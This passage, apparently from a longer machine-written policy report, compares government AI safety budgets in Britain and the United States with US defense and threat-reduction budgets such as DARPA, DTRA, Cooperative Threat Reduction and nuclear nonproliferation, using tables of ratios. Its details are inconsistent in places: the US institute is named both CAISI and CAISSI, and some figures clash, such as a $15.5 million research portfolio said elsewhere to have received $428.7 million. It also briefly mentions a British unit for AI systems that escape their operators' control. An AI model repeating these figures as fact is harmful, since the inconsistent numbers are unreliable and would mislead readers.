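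Any figure for the cost of these programs is an estimate, because IARPA's program budgets are secret, like most of the intelligence budget, and neither agency publishes a total for AI reliability. DARPA runs about 250 programs at a time on its $4.322 billion budget, an average of about $17 million a year each. If AI Quantified and SABER are average, together they cost about $35 million (£26 million) a year. The real figure could easily be half or double that, and DARPA's other AI projects probably include some reliability work too.

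Subtracting the $35 million (£26 million) from DARPA's budget, so that it counts only as AI safety spending, lowers the agency's total by less than 1%. The money matters much more to the AI safety total, because it is about as much as all the public research money outside the institutes' own budgets.

The same counting problem arises in the UK Budget of October 2026, which gave £165 million to biosecurity, £130 million to two cyber-defense projects and £40 million to the National Agentic Security Unit, in addition to AISI's £120 million. techUK's total of "£415m+" for AI security includes the biosecurity, cyber and AISI money but not the £40 million for the unit. Adding the unit brings the total to £455 million, of which £335 million is outside AISI.

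The biosecurity money is the largest item and the hardest to justify counting as AI safety spending. HM Treasury divides it into £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for wider surveillance and for developing medical countermeasures. Both could help against a pathogen designed with AI, but they would also help against a natural epidemic, and the £65 million would be useful even without AI. The United States pays for similar work through Cooperative Threat Reduction, which helps other countries detect dangerous outbreaks. Counting the British money would therefore put the same kind of work on both sides of the comparison, as AI safety in Britain and threat reduction in the United States, though no money would be counted twice.

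The cyber lines are £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British companies. The £154 million that Professional Security (2026) reports for cyber defenses probably includes both projects and £24 million of other work, so it shouldn't be added to these figures. Both projects use AI to protect computer networks and may well reduce the damage from AI-assisted attacks, but neither makes any AI system more reliable or tests whether one is dangerous. Similar spending in the United States would mostly be in defense and homeland security budgets.

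The National Agentic Security Unit is closest to AI safety in the usual sense, because it deals with AI systems that have escaped their operators' control. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy would together develop ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI may do some of that work for the new unit, and if the unit pays AISI, the payment would appear in both budgets.

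### The narrow and broad totals

The Treasury gives no period for any of these October lines. The table below spreads them over three years from April 2027, the most plausible period for AISI's extra £120 million. For research outside the institutes' budgets, it uses £26 million, the midpoint of the £22–30 million range, and assumes the same rate continues into 2027–28. It keeps the American institute at $10 million in both years.

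| £ million a year | 2026–27 | 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the institutes' budgets | 26 | 26 |
| British and American institutes | 67 | 107 |
| **Narrow total** | **93** | **133** |
| Two DARPA programs (assumed) | 26 | 26 |
| UK biosecurity | 0 | 55 |
| UK cyber-defense projects | 0 | 43 |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | 0 | 13 |
| **Broad total** | **119** | **270** |

The narrow total is about $125 million for 2026–27 and $178 million for 2027–28. The broad total is about $159 million and then $362 million. Research funding alone, without the two institutes, is £26 million in both years on the narrow count and rises from £52 million to £163 million on the broad count. Some of the broad money isn't strictly for research, since the cyber projects and the incident unit will mostly run services.

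AISI's budget affects the narrow total most. Safeguarded AI accounts for £15 million of the £26 million in research. If ARIA's move into cybersecurity is taken to put the program outside AI safety, about £11 million of research a year remains. The AISI grant schemes hardly affect the total, because the institute's budget already covers most or all of the public money in them.

The October 2026 lines affect the broad total most, supplying £111 million of the £270 million in 2027–28. Biosecurity accounts for half of that £111 million. Spreading the four lines over two years instead of three would raise the 2027–28 total to about £327 million, but the total would then drop sharply in the third year. Leaving out biosecurity and the cyber projects, on the grounds that they protect people from attackers rather than make AI safer, would reduce the £270 million to £172 million.

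Including UKRI, which both totals omit, could also change the figures. Its AI budget for 2027–28 is £363 million. If 5% of it went to work on making AI trustworthy, that would be about £18 million, more than Safeguarded AI spends in a year. At 1%, it would be less than £4 million.

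## Counting defense research and threat-reduction budgets

The defense figures are easier to find than the AI safety ones, though also easier to add up wrongly. The Pentagon publishes its budget to the nearest thousand dollars, but it splits individual agencies' funding across several volumes, gives some programs their own accounts, and lists research managed by one agency under a different program. A careful total has to include all of an agency's funding without counting any of it twice.

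Most of the figures come from two documents that accompanied the president's 2027 budget request. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) covers research, development, testing and evaluation, and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit O-1* (2026) covers operating costs such as salaries and services. Both give the actual figure for fiscal 2025, the amount Congress enacted for 2026 and the request for 2027. Both use "total obligational authority", which is roughly the value of the commitments the department can make with that year's money. For these programs, it is close enough to an appropriation to treat as one.

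The 2026 totals below leave out money from a large law that Congress passed in 2025 through a budget procedure called reconciliation, because Congress provided that money once and may not do so again. The department is spending some of it in 2026 on top of its regular appropriations. Of the programs counted here, only DARPA gets any.

The 2027 figures are only requests. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed neither the defense authorization act nor the defense appropriations act for that year by the summer of 2026.

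### DARPA and the cost of one program

Fiscal 2024 is a sensible starting year because the US AI institute had no money of its own before then. DARPA puts its enacted budget for that year at $4.122 billion. In 2025 it had $4.409 billion, about $40 million more than the president requested. Congress enacted $4.322 billion for 2026, and the request for 2027 is $5.039 billion.

DARPA's 2027 request is 17% above its 2026 appropriation. But DARPA also has $467 million of reconciliation money in 2026, and including it reduces the increase to 5%. A separate fund for Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile shield, contains another $697.7 million for DARPA in 2026 and $174.3 million in 2027. Including both the reconciliation money and the Golden Dome money turns the increase into a 5% decrease.

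| What the DARPA figure includes | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation or request | $4.322 billion | $5.039 billion | +17% |
| Plus reconciliation money | $4.789 billion | $5.039 billion | +5% |
| Plus Golden Dome money | $5.486 billion | $5.214 billion | −5% |

The regular figure is the best one to compare with AI safety budgets because it reflects what Congress gives DARPA in an ordinary year, and the Golden Dome money is for missile defense. The $4.789 billion figure is the better measure of how much research DARPA can pay for in 2026.

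The department divides DARPA's budget by how close the research is to use. In 2026, basic research has $345 million, applied research has $1,738 million, and advanced technology development, in which teams build and test prototypes, has $2,109 million, nearly half the total. The remaining $129 million is for management. The AI safety institutes mostly test other people's systems, so it is hard to match them to one of these stages. Alignment research would mostly fall under basic or applied research.

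Below those stages, the budget lists lines that are too broad to show what any one program costs. Two of them, "DARPA Advanced Technology Development" and "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", account for about two-thirds of the 2026 appropriation. Until 2025, most lines were named after a technology, such as information and communications technology ($353 million) or electronics ($621 million). The new lines are mostly named after a military purpose, so a reader can't extend the old figures for computing research into 2026.

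The earlier average for roughly 250 programs, about $17 million a year each, therefore has to serve as a rough guide to program size. That is about 1.7 times the maximum CAISSI can receive in 2026.

The average probably overstates what a typical program costs, because a program that builds an aircraft needs far more money than one that develops software. If 50 large programs received half of the budget, the other 200 would average about $10.5 million each, almost the same as CAISSI's maximum. Alongside its multi-year programs, DARPA also funds smaller efforts, including "seedlings", which test whether an unlikely idea deserves a full program, and open competitions in which one team can win up to $10 million, as much as CAISSI gets for a year of testing.

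If Congress granted both requests for 2027 and DARPA kept the same number of programs, the comparison would reverse. An average program would cost about $20 million, while CAISSI would have $27 million. CAISSI would then have the budget of one fairly large DARPA program, but a DARPA program ends after a few years and mostly pays outside teams, while an institute has to keep its own staff.

### Where DTRA's money sits

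DTRA's budget is spread across several lines. In fiscal 2026, it includes $684.4 million for operations, $68.9 million in a separate cyber line, $582.4 million for research, and $282.8 million for the CTR account, for a total of $1,618 million. This sum leaves out the procurement budget, where the agency's equipment purchases would appear, so the true total may be slightly higher.

The 2027 request for the same four parts is $1,642 million, an increase of 1.5%, but the mix would change a good deal:

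- Research would rise by 22%, to $709.8 million.
- Operations would fall by 7%, to $637.5 million.
- CTR would fall by 22%, to $221.3 million.
- The cyber line would rise by 7%, to $73.5 million.

Research would overtake operations as DTRA's largest budget line. Nearly all of the increase in research funding comes from the development of advanced technology for countering weapons of mass destruction, whose budget would rise from $374.5 million to $509.2 million. The agency's overall budget would hold steady, but funding to help other countries secure dangerous materials would fall by more than a fifth.

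Operations were higher still in 2025, at $839.3 million, but part of the drop since then may come from comparing an actual figure with an enacted one. Only an actual figure can include money that the department moved into a budget line during the year.

Whether research belongs in the comparison also depends on its purpose. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2025) describes a research portfolio that concentrates on China's weapons of mass destruction. Some of the research is defensive, such as modeling how a nuclear attack would damage connected networks or detecting radioactive material from a distance, and some is meant to find ways to disable or destroy an enemy's weapons programs. The defensive work is roughly comparable to testing AI systems for danger, but the offensive work has no equivalent in the AI safety budgets.

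Prevention is also only part of what the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) does. The agency lists five core functions, one of which is preventing and eliminating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including through Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), treaty verification and training for partner countries. The other four are support for the US nuclear deterrent, new equipment for US forces, expert advice to commanders, and help with military plans and exercises. DTRA's budget lines don't follow these functions, so the preventive part of its operations line can't be separated out. The CTR account is the only part of the agency's budget that is entirely preventive.

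DTRA's basic research budget is comparable in size to that of the US AI institute, CAISI. It is $15.5 million in 2026, about one and a half times CAISI's maximum. DTRA describes it as the country's main basic research portfolio dedicated to countering weapons of mass destruction, and it funds work at universities, in government and in industry. The portfolio received $428.7 million before fiscal 2024. In 2024 it received $21.4 million, because Congress added $7 million for research on materials in extreme environments. Public funding for long-term research on weapons of mass destruction can therefore be nearly as small as public funding for AI testing. The hundreds of millions in DTRA's budget go to developing technology that forces could use.

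### Threat reduction abroad

The CTR account has shrunk each year since 2024, from an appropriation of $351.0 million that year to $296.1 million in 2025 and $282.8 million in 2026. The 2027 request is for $221.3 million, 37% below the 2024 appropriation, though Congress may well settle on a different amount.

The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) attributes the 2027 CTR figure to new strategic priorities and to getting allies and partners to share more of the burden. DTRA says it is adjusting the program to fit a government-wide review of foreign assistance. Neither explanation includes a decline in the danger. A lower CTR budget would narrow the gap between US spending on prevention and on AI safety without any new money for AI safety.

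The department's justification names these areas of work:

- the Biological Threat Reduction Program
- the Proliferation Prevention Program
- Global Nuclear Security
- the Chemical Security Program
- transporting, eliminating and disposing of weapons, their parts and related materials

It gives a single sum for all of them, which doesn't show how much of the cut would fall on biology and how much on nuclear security. That split would help the comparison on the broad count, because the closest US counterpart to Britain's new biosecurity money is CTR's biological program. Dividing the whole CTR budget by British biosecurity spending would include nuclear and chemical work on the US side only.

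The operations budget still lists the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) account under "FSU Threat Reduction". FSU stands for the former Soviet Union, where the program started. CTR now works with governments worldwide, including their civilian departments. The old label could lead a reader to assume the program has ended and leave it out.

DTRA also runs an International Counter-Proliferation Program, with $6.7 million in 2026 and a request for $5.7 million in 2027. The department lists it as an operations cost, so DTRA's operations line probably already includes it, and adding it separately would count it twice. The error would be minor, since the program is less than 1% of DTRA's budget.

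### Chemical and biological defense

The Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops equipment and medicines that protect US forces from chemical and biological attack. Its research budget was $1,201 million in 2025 and is $1,118 million in 2026. The request for 2027 is $1,370 million, 23% more than in 2026. These figures exclude the program's procurement budget, which appears in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Budget Estimates FY 2027*.

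This program is awkward to count because DTRA took over its science and technology work when the agency opened, but the budget gives the whole program its own line, separate from DTRA's. In defense budgets, "science and technology" usually means the first three stages of research, which account for $473 million of the program's $1,118 million in 2026. The rest pays for later development, improvements to equipment already in use, and management.

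If DTRA still runs all of the early research, it manages an estimated $2,092 million, compared with $1,618 million in its own budget. Either figure is reasonable, depending on the question. Adding the whole chemical and biological program to the larger figure gives $3,210 million, but this counts $473 million twice. The two budgets together total $2,736 million.

Judged only by its purpose, the chemical and biological defense program is further from AI safety than Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is. It tries to keep soldiers alive and able to fight if someone uses a chemical or biological weapon, whereas CTR tries to stop anyone from getting one. There is still a case for including the defense program, since vaccines and detectors reduce the harm from an event that may never happen. Leaving it out would also make threat-reduction spending look much smaller than it is. The final table therefore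 lists it on its own line so that readers can exclude it.

### Nuclear nonproliferation: a rise and a cut in the same year

The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists $2,367.0 million for the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account in 2026 and a request of $2,389.6 million for 2027, an increase of $22.6 million, or 1%. It also reports that members of Congress raised concerns about "proposed cuts" to the account's budget and staff. Both the increase and the cuts are accurate descriptions, because the account funds more than nonproliferation work and the 2026 figure is net of some money from earlier years.

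Here are the parts of the account, in millions of dollars:

| Part of the DNN account | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation programs | 1,884.0 | 1,689.9 | −194.2 |
| Nuclear counterterrorism and incident response | 531.5 | 685.6 | +154.1 |
| Pensions of former contractor staff | 0.5 | 14.1 | +13.6 |
| Unspent money from earlier years | −49.0 | 0 | +49.0 |
| **Account total** | **2,367.0** | **2,389.6** | **+22.6** |

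In 2026 the agency is using $49 million left over from earlier years, so Congress had to provide that much less new money. Including the leftover money, the account pays for $2,416 million of work in 2026. The 2027 request is 1% less than that total, but more than the new money Congress provided for 2026.

The mix of spending would change more. Nonproliferation programs would lose 10%, while counterterrorism and incident response would gain 29%. The latter includes the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which protects major events such as the 2026 World Cup. Spending would shift from keeping nuclear material out of dangerous hands toward responding to attempts to use it.

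Some of the reduction in nonproliferation is less severe than it looks. Global Material Security, which protects nuclear and radioactive materials and helps catch smugglers, would fall by 26%, to $390.6 million. NNSA says the program will still be using money that Congress gave it in 2026 beyond the president's request. Material Management and Minimization, which removes weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from civilian sites, would fall by 19%, to $265.8 million. Part of that drop is a transfer, because NNSA is moving the operation of some facilities to its plutonium production budget, and that work would continue under the weapons budget. Another part reflects a May 2025 executive order that halted a plan to dilute and dispose of surplus US plutonium.

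The other two main programs would hardly change. Nonproliferation and Arms Control, which includes tools for verifying treaties and monitoring Iran's nuclear capabilities, would get $214.5 million. Research and development on detecting foreign weapons production and nuclear explosions would get $819.0 million, almost half of the nonproliferation funding.

None of these figures reflect staff numbers, because NNSA pays its federal employees from a separate salaries account, which would rise by 10% in 2027. NNSA could therefore cut nonproliferation staff while both accounts grew. A complete cost for DNN would include a share of those salaries.

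Congress could still make a much deeper cut. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the account $2,084.8 million, 13% less than the request and 12% less than the 2026 appropriation. The committee says its reductions should make other countries less dependent on US help. Both chambers' armed services committees included the full request in their authorization bills. $2.4 billion is a fair round figure for 2026, but it remains uncertain for 2027 until the final spending law passes.

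Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) and Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) both try to secure nuclear material in other countries. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes threats that also fall within CTR's field: expanding arsenals in Russia and China, Iran's nuclear activities, and terrorists seeking radioactive material. But separate accounts in separate departments fund the two programs, so their budgets can be added without double counting.

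### The British side of the comparison

Every defense line above is American, while British money makes up almost nine-tenths of the clear institute budgets for AI safety. Dividing DARPA's budget by AISI's therefore compares heavy American spending on defense research with heavy British spending on AI testing. The ratio can't show whether either government gives AI safety a small share of its own security spending.

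A British ratio needs British defense figures for the same financial year as AISI's £60 million. The Ministry of Defence's science and innovation spending is the natural counterpart for research. The ministry's main laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, does much of its work for the ministry, so adding the laboratory's income to the ministry's research spending would count some of the money twice. The ministry's spending on developing particular weapons should be excluded, for the same reason as in the American case.

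Britain's counterpart to CTR is its work helping other countries secure nuclear, chemical and biological materials. More than one department has paid for this, partly through a G7 partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so the total must combine several budgets. As with the AI grants, it should count money once, where Parliament provides it, even if one department passes it to another.

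ARIA's budget would be a poor substitute for a defense budget. Although ARIA's design resembles DARPA's, it is a civilian body that DSIT funds, and its Safeguarded AI program is already in the narrow count of AI safety spending. Comparing AISI with ARIA can show how Britain funds an AI institute relative to high-risk research in general, but not relative to defense.

The table at the end of this section covers only the United States. Its rows are a fair comparison for CAISI and other US spending on AI safety, but a weaker one for AISI, because the UK government may spend far less on the equivalent programs.

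### Weapons, missile defense and intelligence

DARPA accounts for only about 3% of the department's research budget, which is $144.9 billion in regular appropriations for 2026. Most of the rest develops aircraft, ships, missiles and other equipment for fighting, which this comparison excludes. That equipment could arguably count as threat reduction because strong forces deter wars that might be catastrophic, but so could almost the whole defense budget, and the comparison would then be between AI safety and national defense. DARPA is included because it funds uncertain research, and the threat-reduction lines are included because of their purpose.

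NNSA requested $32.8 billion for 2027, but $27.4 billion of that is for maintaining and building nuclear warheads. Naval reactors and Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) each account for about $2.4 billion. Counting the whole budget as nuclear safety spending would overstate what the agency spends on nonproliferation by a factor of almost 14.

Missile defense is harder to classify. It resembles some AI safety work because it exists to limit the damage from an attack that may never come, but the money mostly buys interceptors, radars and tests, and the amounts vary widely from year to year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts funding for THAAD, a system that shoots down missiles near the end of their flight, at $1.4 billion in 2026 and $12.4 billion in the 2027 request, including reconciliation money. That increase is larger than the 2027 requests for DARPA, DTRA, chemical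 and biological defense research, and DNN combined. Including missile defense would turn a comparison of research and prevention budgets into one of planned U.S. interceptor purchases. Readers who still want to include it can start with the Missile Defense Agency's research budget, which is $7.6 billion in regular 2026 appropriations.

These totals exclude intelligence spending because its purposes are secret. Classified programs make up $31.6 billion of the department's regular research appropriations for 2026, more than a fifth of the total. Some of that money surely goes to tracking foreign weapons programs, so the threat-reduction total is too low by an unknown amount. The AI safety total may also be too low, since intelligence agencies may study dangerous AI systems in secret.

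This comparison also excludes the budget for destroying the United States' own chemical weapons. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026) lists $772.0 million for this work in 2025, but only $213.3 million in 2026. Destroying these weapons is clearly threat reduction, but the work is nearly finished, and including it would make the end of a single project look like a collapse in US spending on prevention.

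A few small research lines under the Secretary of Defense's office would qualify, including work on counterproliferation, eliminating chemical and biological weapons, and defense against radiological attack. They total about $45 million in 2026, more than four times CAISSI's maximum. But they are less than 1% of the threat-reduction total, so leaving them out barely changes it.

### Adding the lines

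Most double counting in these budgets comes from a few overlaps:

- DTRA's total of $1,618 million already contains CTR. Anyone who lists CTR separately should use $1,336 million for the rest of DTRA.
- The chemical and biological program has its own budget line. It can be added to DTRA's budget, but not to a figure for all the money that DTRA manages.
- The department's security cooperation budget, $5.2 billion in 2026, includes the whole of CTR.
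- DARPA's Golden Dome money comes from the missile-defense fund, so it should stay out unless missile defense is in.
- On the broad count, the $35 million estimated earlier for DARPA's AI reliability work has to come off DARPA's total.

With those overlaps removed, the threat-reduction lines total $5.1 billion in 2026 and $5.4 billion in the 2027 request, a rise of 6%. Including DARPA would bring the totals to $9.4 billion and $10.4 billion. DARPA is better kept separate because an AI safety institute's budget could be small compared with a research agency's but large compared with a prevention program's.

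The closest match for AI safety is probably a narrower total made up of CTR and the three DNN programs that secure materials, remove them from civilian use and verify agreements. These programs have $1,348 million in 2026 and would have $1,092 million in 2027, a fall of 19%. The total is somewhat too low because it leaves out the treaty inspectors in DTRA's operations line, and the fall overstates the drop in activity because of the transfers and leftover money in DNN. Even so, the requests would increase threat-reduction spending overall while cutting the work that most resembles what AI safety institutes do.

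The table gives amounts in millions of dollars for US fiscal years. The Congressional Research Service's breakdown of DNN starts in 2026, so the totals that include DNN start there too.

| US budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTRA operations, including cyber | 892 | 753 | 711 |
| DTRA research | 638 | 582 | 710 |
| CTR | 296 | 283 | 221 |
| **DTRA with CTR** | **1,826** | **1,618** | **1,642** |
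| Chemical and Biological Defense Program, research only | 1,201 | 1,118 | 1,370 |
| DNN | – | 2,367 | 2,390 |
| **All threat-reduction lines** | – | **5,103** | **5,402** |
| Of which CTR and the three closest DNN programs | – | 1,348 | 1,092 |
| DARPA, regular budget | 4,409 | 4,322 | 5,039 |
| **Threat reduction plus DARPA** | – | **9,425** | **10,441** |

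## Putting the figures on one scale

The defense lines are mostly appropriations for a single US fiscal year. The AI safety money comes in several currencies, partly as yearly budgets and partly as totals for several years. Five steps make the two sides comparable:

1. Choose the same year and the same type of figure for both sides.
2. Divide any multi-year total by the number of years it covers.
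3. Convert everything to one currency at one exchange rate.
4. If the figures still come from different years, adjust the older one for inflation.
5. Divide the defense budget by the AI safety budget.

In symbols, the spending ratio R is:

R = D ÷ A, where A = (T ÷ n) × e × p

D is the defense budget for one year. T is the AI safety figure the government published, n is the number of years it covers, e is the exchange rate and p is the price adjustment. For CAISI, the US institute, n, e and p are all 1, so A equals T, which is $10 million. For AISI, its British counterpart, T is £240 million, n is 4 and e is 1.34 dollars to the pound, so A is about $80 million.

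The ratios run from below 1 to above 500, so the base-10 logarithm is also useful: log₁₀ R = log₁₀ D − log₁₀ A. This is the gap in orders of magnitude, so equal budgets give 0, a ratio of 100 gives 2, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative number. Doubling either budget moves the logarithm by 0.3, while a 10% error moves it by about 0.04. A slightly wrong exchange rate therefore hardly matters, but a mistake about what to count can move the result by a whole unit.

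Britain's 2026–27 financial year overlaps US fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027 by six months each, so the years can't be matched exactly. The ratios here use fiscal 2026 for the defense side because the 2027 figures are requests. Averaging the two years would raise the ratio of DARPA's budget to AISI's from 54 to about 58. The figures also differ slightly in type, since AISI's £60 million is a departmental plan and CAISI's $10 million is a ceiling. DSIT plans to move some research money between years when projects run late, so AISI's four-year average is more dependable than any single year's figure.

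Inflation doesn't affect the ratio between two budgets from the same year, but it matters when following one program over time. CAISSI's funding has stayed at about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* gives an inflation rate of 2.7% for 2025. If prices rose at that rate for two years, CAISSI's 2026 funding buys what about $9.5 million bought in 2024. DARPA's budget grew by 4.9% over the same period, almost keeping up with prices. It was 412 times CAISSI's in 2024, 441 times in 2025 and 432 times in 2026, so the ratio has been fairly stable since CAISSI first had its own funding.

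### The American institute and the American programs

CAISSI and the defense programs are all American, and their budgets are in the same currency and fiscal year, so comparing them requires the fewest assumptions. DARPA's $4,322 million is 432 times CAISSI's $10 million, a difference of 2.6 orders of magnitude. Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN), at $2,367 million, is 237 times CAISSI's budget, or 2.4 orders of magnitude larger. The table adds the other budget lines, and its last two columns compare the same American budgets with AISI's $80 million.

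| US budget line, fiscal 2026 | $ million | Ratio to CAISSI | Log₁₀ | Ratio to AISI | Log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 283 | 28 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Chemical and biological defense research | 1,118 | 112 | 2.0 | 14 | 1.1 |
| CTR and the three closest DNN programs | 1,348 | 135 | 2.1 | 17 | 1.2 |
| DTRA with CTR | 1,618 | 162 | 2.2 | 20 | 1.3 |
| DNN | 2,367 | 237 | 2.4 | 30 | 1.5 |
| DARPA | 4,322 | 432 | 2.6 | 54 | 1.7 |
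| All threat-reduction lines | 5,103 | 510 | 2.7 | 64 | 1.8 |

The DARPA ratio of 432 is approximate. It would be 393 with the $11 million that NIST lists as CAISSI's base, and 617 if CAISSI received only $7 million, which the law would allow. Adding DARPA's one-time reconciliation money gives 479. "About 430" is a fair summary, and all of these ratios are between 2.6 and 2.8 orders of magnitude.

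The choice of defense program matters far more. The ratio for Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the closest match in purpose, is 28, one-fifteenth of DARPA's. People who want a dramatic number will tend to choose DARPA, and those who think the gap is exaggerated will tend to choose CTR. Both ratios are correct, but DARPA's compares U.S. spending on testing AI with spending on high-risk military research, while CTR's compares it with spending on one established program for keeping dangerous materials out of the wrong hands.

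### The British institute in dollars

DARPA's budget is 54 times AISI's, and DNN's is about 30 times AISI's. Both ratios are one-eighth of those for CAISSI, because AISI's budget is eight times as large as CAISSI's.

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the AI Biosecurity Lab's budget as 100 million euros, or $134 million. HM Treasury announced £100 million, so "euros" must be a slip for "pounds", and the dollar figure confirms the exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound. The article makes the same slip with AISI's £120 million. Converting that sum from euros would give too few dollars, and so too high a ratio.

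Ordinary changes in the exchange rate would have little effect on the comparison. The ratio of DARPA's budget to AISI's would be 49 if the pound rose by 10% and 60 if it fell by 10%.

The October 2026 addition has a larger effect. The next table shows the £120 million spread over time in the three ways described earlier. It keeps the American budgets at their 2026 amounts because Congress has not yet settled the defense budgets for most of the years in which AISI would get the money.

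| Assumption about the £120 million | AISI's yearly budget | DARPA ÷ AISI | DNN ÷ AISI | CTR ÷ AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives in 2026–27 | £60 million ($80 million) | 54 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Four years from 2026–27 | £90 million ($121 million) | 36 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Three years from 2027–28 | £100 million ($134 million) | 32 | 18 | 2.1 |
| Two years from 2027–28 | £120 million ($161 million) | 27 | 15 | 1.8 |

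Each way of spreading the money lowers the gap by 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the Treasury put the whole sum into one year, the ratio of DARPA's budget to AISI's would drop to 18 for that year and then return to 54. If the money is spread over three years and DARPA's budget stays near its 2026 amount, "about 30 times from 2027–28" is a reasonable description of the DARPA–AISI gap.

### Shares of GDP and of defense spending

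Dividing American defense budgets by AISI's budget compares spending by a large economy with spending by a much smaller one. One way to adjust for this is to compare each program's budget with its own country's GDP and defense spending.

The figures below are based on rough inputs, including an assumed 2026 GDP of $32 trillion for the United States and £3.1 trillion for Britain. US national defense spending is about $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count. Under HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), British defense spending is due to reach 2.6% of GDP from 2027, or roughly £81 billion. The British defense column is for 2027–28, a year later than the American one. An error of about 5% in any of these inputs would not change the pattern.

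| Program | Per million of GDP | Per million of defense spending |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, $10 million | $0.31 | $10 |
| CTR, $283 million | $9 | $280 |
| DNN, $2,367 million | $74 | $2,370 |
| DARPA, $4,322 million | $135 | $4,320 |
| AISI, £60 million | £19 | £740 |
| AISI, £100 million | £32 | £1,240 |

Britain spends eight times as much on AISI as the United States spends on its own institute in cash, and about 62 times as much as a share of GDP. AISI's share of British GDP is about twice CTR's share of American GDP. DARPA's share of American GDP is seven times AISI's share of British GDP, and DNN's is about four times.

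The share of its resources that a country devotes to something is a reasonable guide to its priorities, but cash is the better guide to how much AI testing its government can pay for. Testing a model costs roughly the same in a small economy as in a large one, and the model may be just as dangerous in both. The American institute's budget is very small on either measure.

The gap is widest when each institute's budget is compared with its own country's total defense budget. The defense budget is about 100,000 times the institute's in the United States (5.0 orders of magnitude) and about 1,300 times in Britain (3.1). Defense budgets also cover ships, aircraft and soldiers' pay, so these ratios reflect national priorities rather than a gap in research or prevention.

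Without the Ministry of Defence's research budget, the closest British match for the DARPA ratio uses a civilian agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its 2026–27 budget is £220 million, 3.7 times AISI's. Moving the estimated £15 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program to the AI safety side lowers the ratio to 2.7. AISI's budget is therefore large relative to Britain's high-risk research spending, but mostly because ARIA is a young agency with about one-fifteenth of DARPA's budget.

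Professional Security reports that Britain's October 2026 Budget gave £400 million for Army drone technology, 3.3 times AISI's £120 million. techUK's broader total for AI security in the same Budget is at least £415 million, slightly more than the drone money. These sums are additions to existing budgets, so they don't show that Britain spends as much on AI security as on defense, or even on drones. The defense budget was already more than a thousand times AISI's. The comparison also assumes that the government will spend both sums over the same period.

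### The narrow and broad counts in one grid

The narrow US count is about $15 million, which combines CAISI's budget with about $5 million a year from the National Science Foundation's safety program. Adding an estimated $35 million for two DARPA programs brings the broad count to about $50 million.

A more generous American count would add the other $45 million that Congress provided for NIST's AI work, for a total of $95 million.

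Each cell in the grid is the American defense budget for fiscal 2026 divided by the AI safety total for that row. The last three rows use the international totals, which are mostly British spending. For the broad counts, the $35 million is subtracted from DARPA's budget.

| AI safety total | CTR | CTR and closest DNN programs | DNN | DARPA | All threat reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI alone, $10 million | 28 | 135 | 237 | 432 | 510 |
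| US narrow, $15 million | 19 | 90 | 158 | 288 | 340 |
| US broad, $50 million | 5.7 | 27 | 47 | 86 | 102 |
| US broad plus other NIST AI work, $95 million | 3.0 | 14 | 25 | 45 | 54 |
| International narrow, 2026–27, $125 million | 2.3 | 11 | 19 | 35 | 41 |
| International broad, 2026–27, $159 million | 1.8 | 8.5 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| International broad, 2027–28, $362 million | 0.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 12 | 14 |

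DARPA's budget is at least 12 times the AI safety total in every cell, and the combined threat-reduction lines are at least 14 times it, so both are more than an order of magnitude larger. DNN is also larger in every cell, but its lowest ratio is 6.5. It is several times the AI safety total, and usually more than ten times.

The claim that the gap is two orders of magnitude is much more fragile. For DARPA and DNN, it holds only when the AI side is CAISSI alone or the narrow American count. For the combined threat-reduction lines, it also holds on the broad American count, but only barely, and a modest change in the $35 million estimate would reverse it. The figure "a hundred times" therefore needs the qualification that it refers to the United States and to a narrow count.

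Whether CTR gets more money than AI safety depends on the count. CTR's budget is 28 times CAISSI's, but on the international broad count for 2027–28, AI safety gets more than CTR. That result depends on including British biosecurity and cyber money and assigning one-third of it to 2027–28. It also compares British plans for one year with an American appropriation for another. Even so, anyone who accepts the broad count can't say that every threat-reduction program is better funded than AI safety.

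The ratio changes by a factor of 36 down a column of the grid, from CAISSI to the largest AI total, and by a factor of 18 across a row, from CTR to all threat reduction. The definition of AI safety spending therefore affects the result about twice as much as the choice of defense program, and both affect it far more than inflation or exchange rates.

The international rows probably understate the gap because every defense budget in the grid is American. The American rows are better to quote when discussing a single government's choices.

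### Two ratios that mislead

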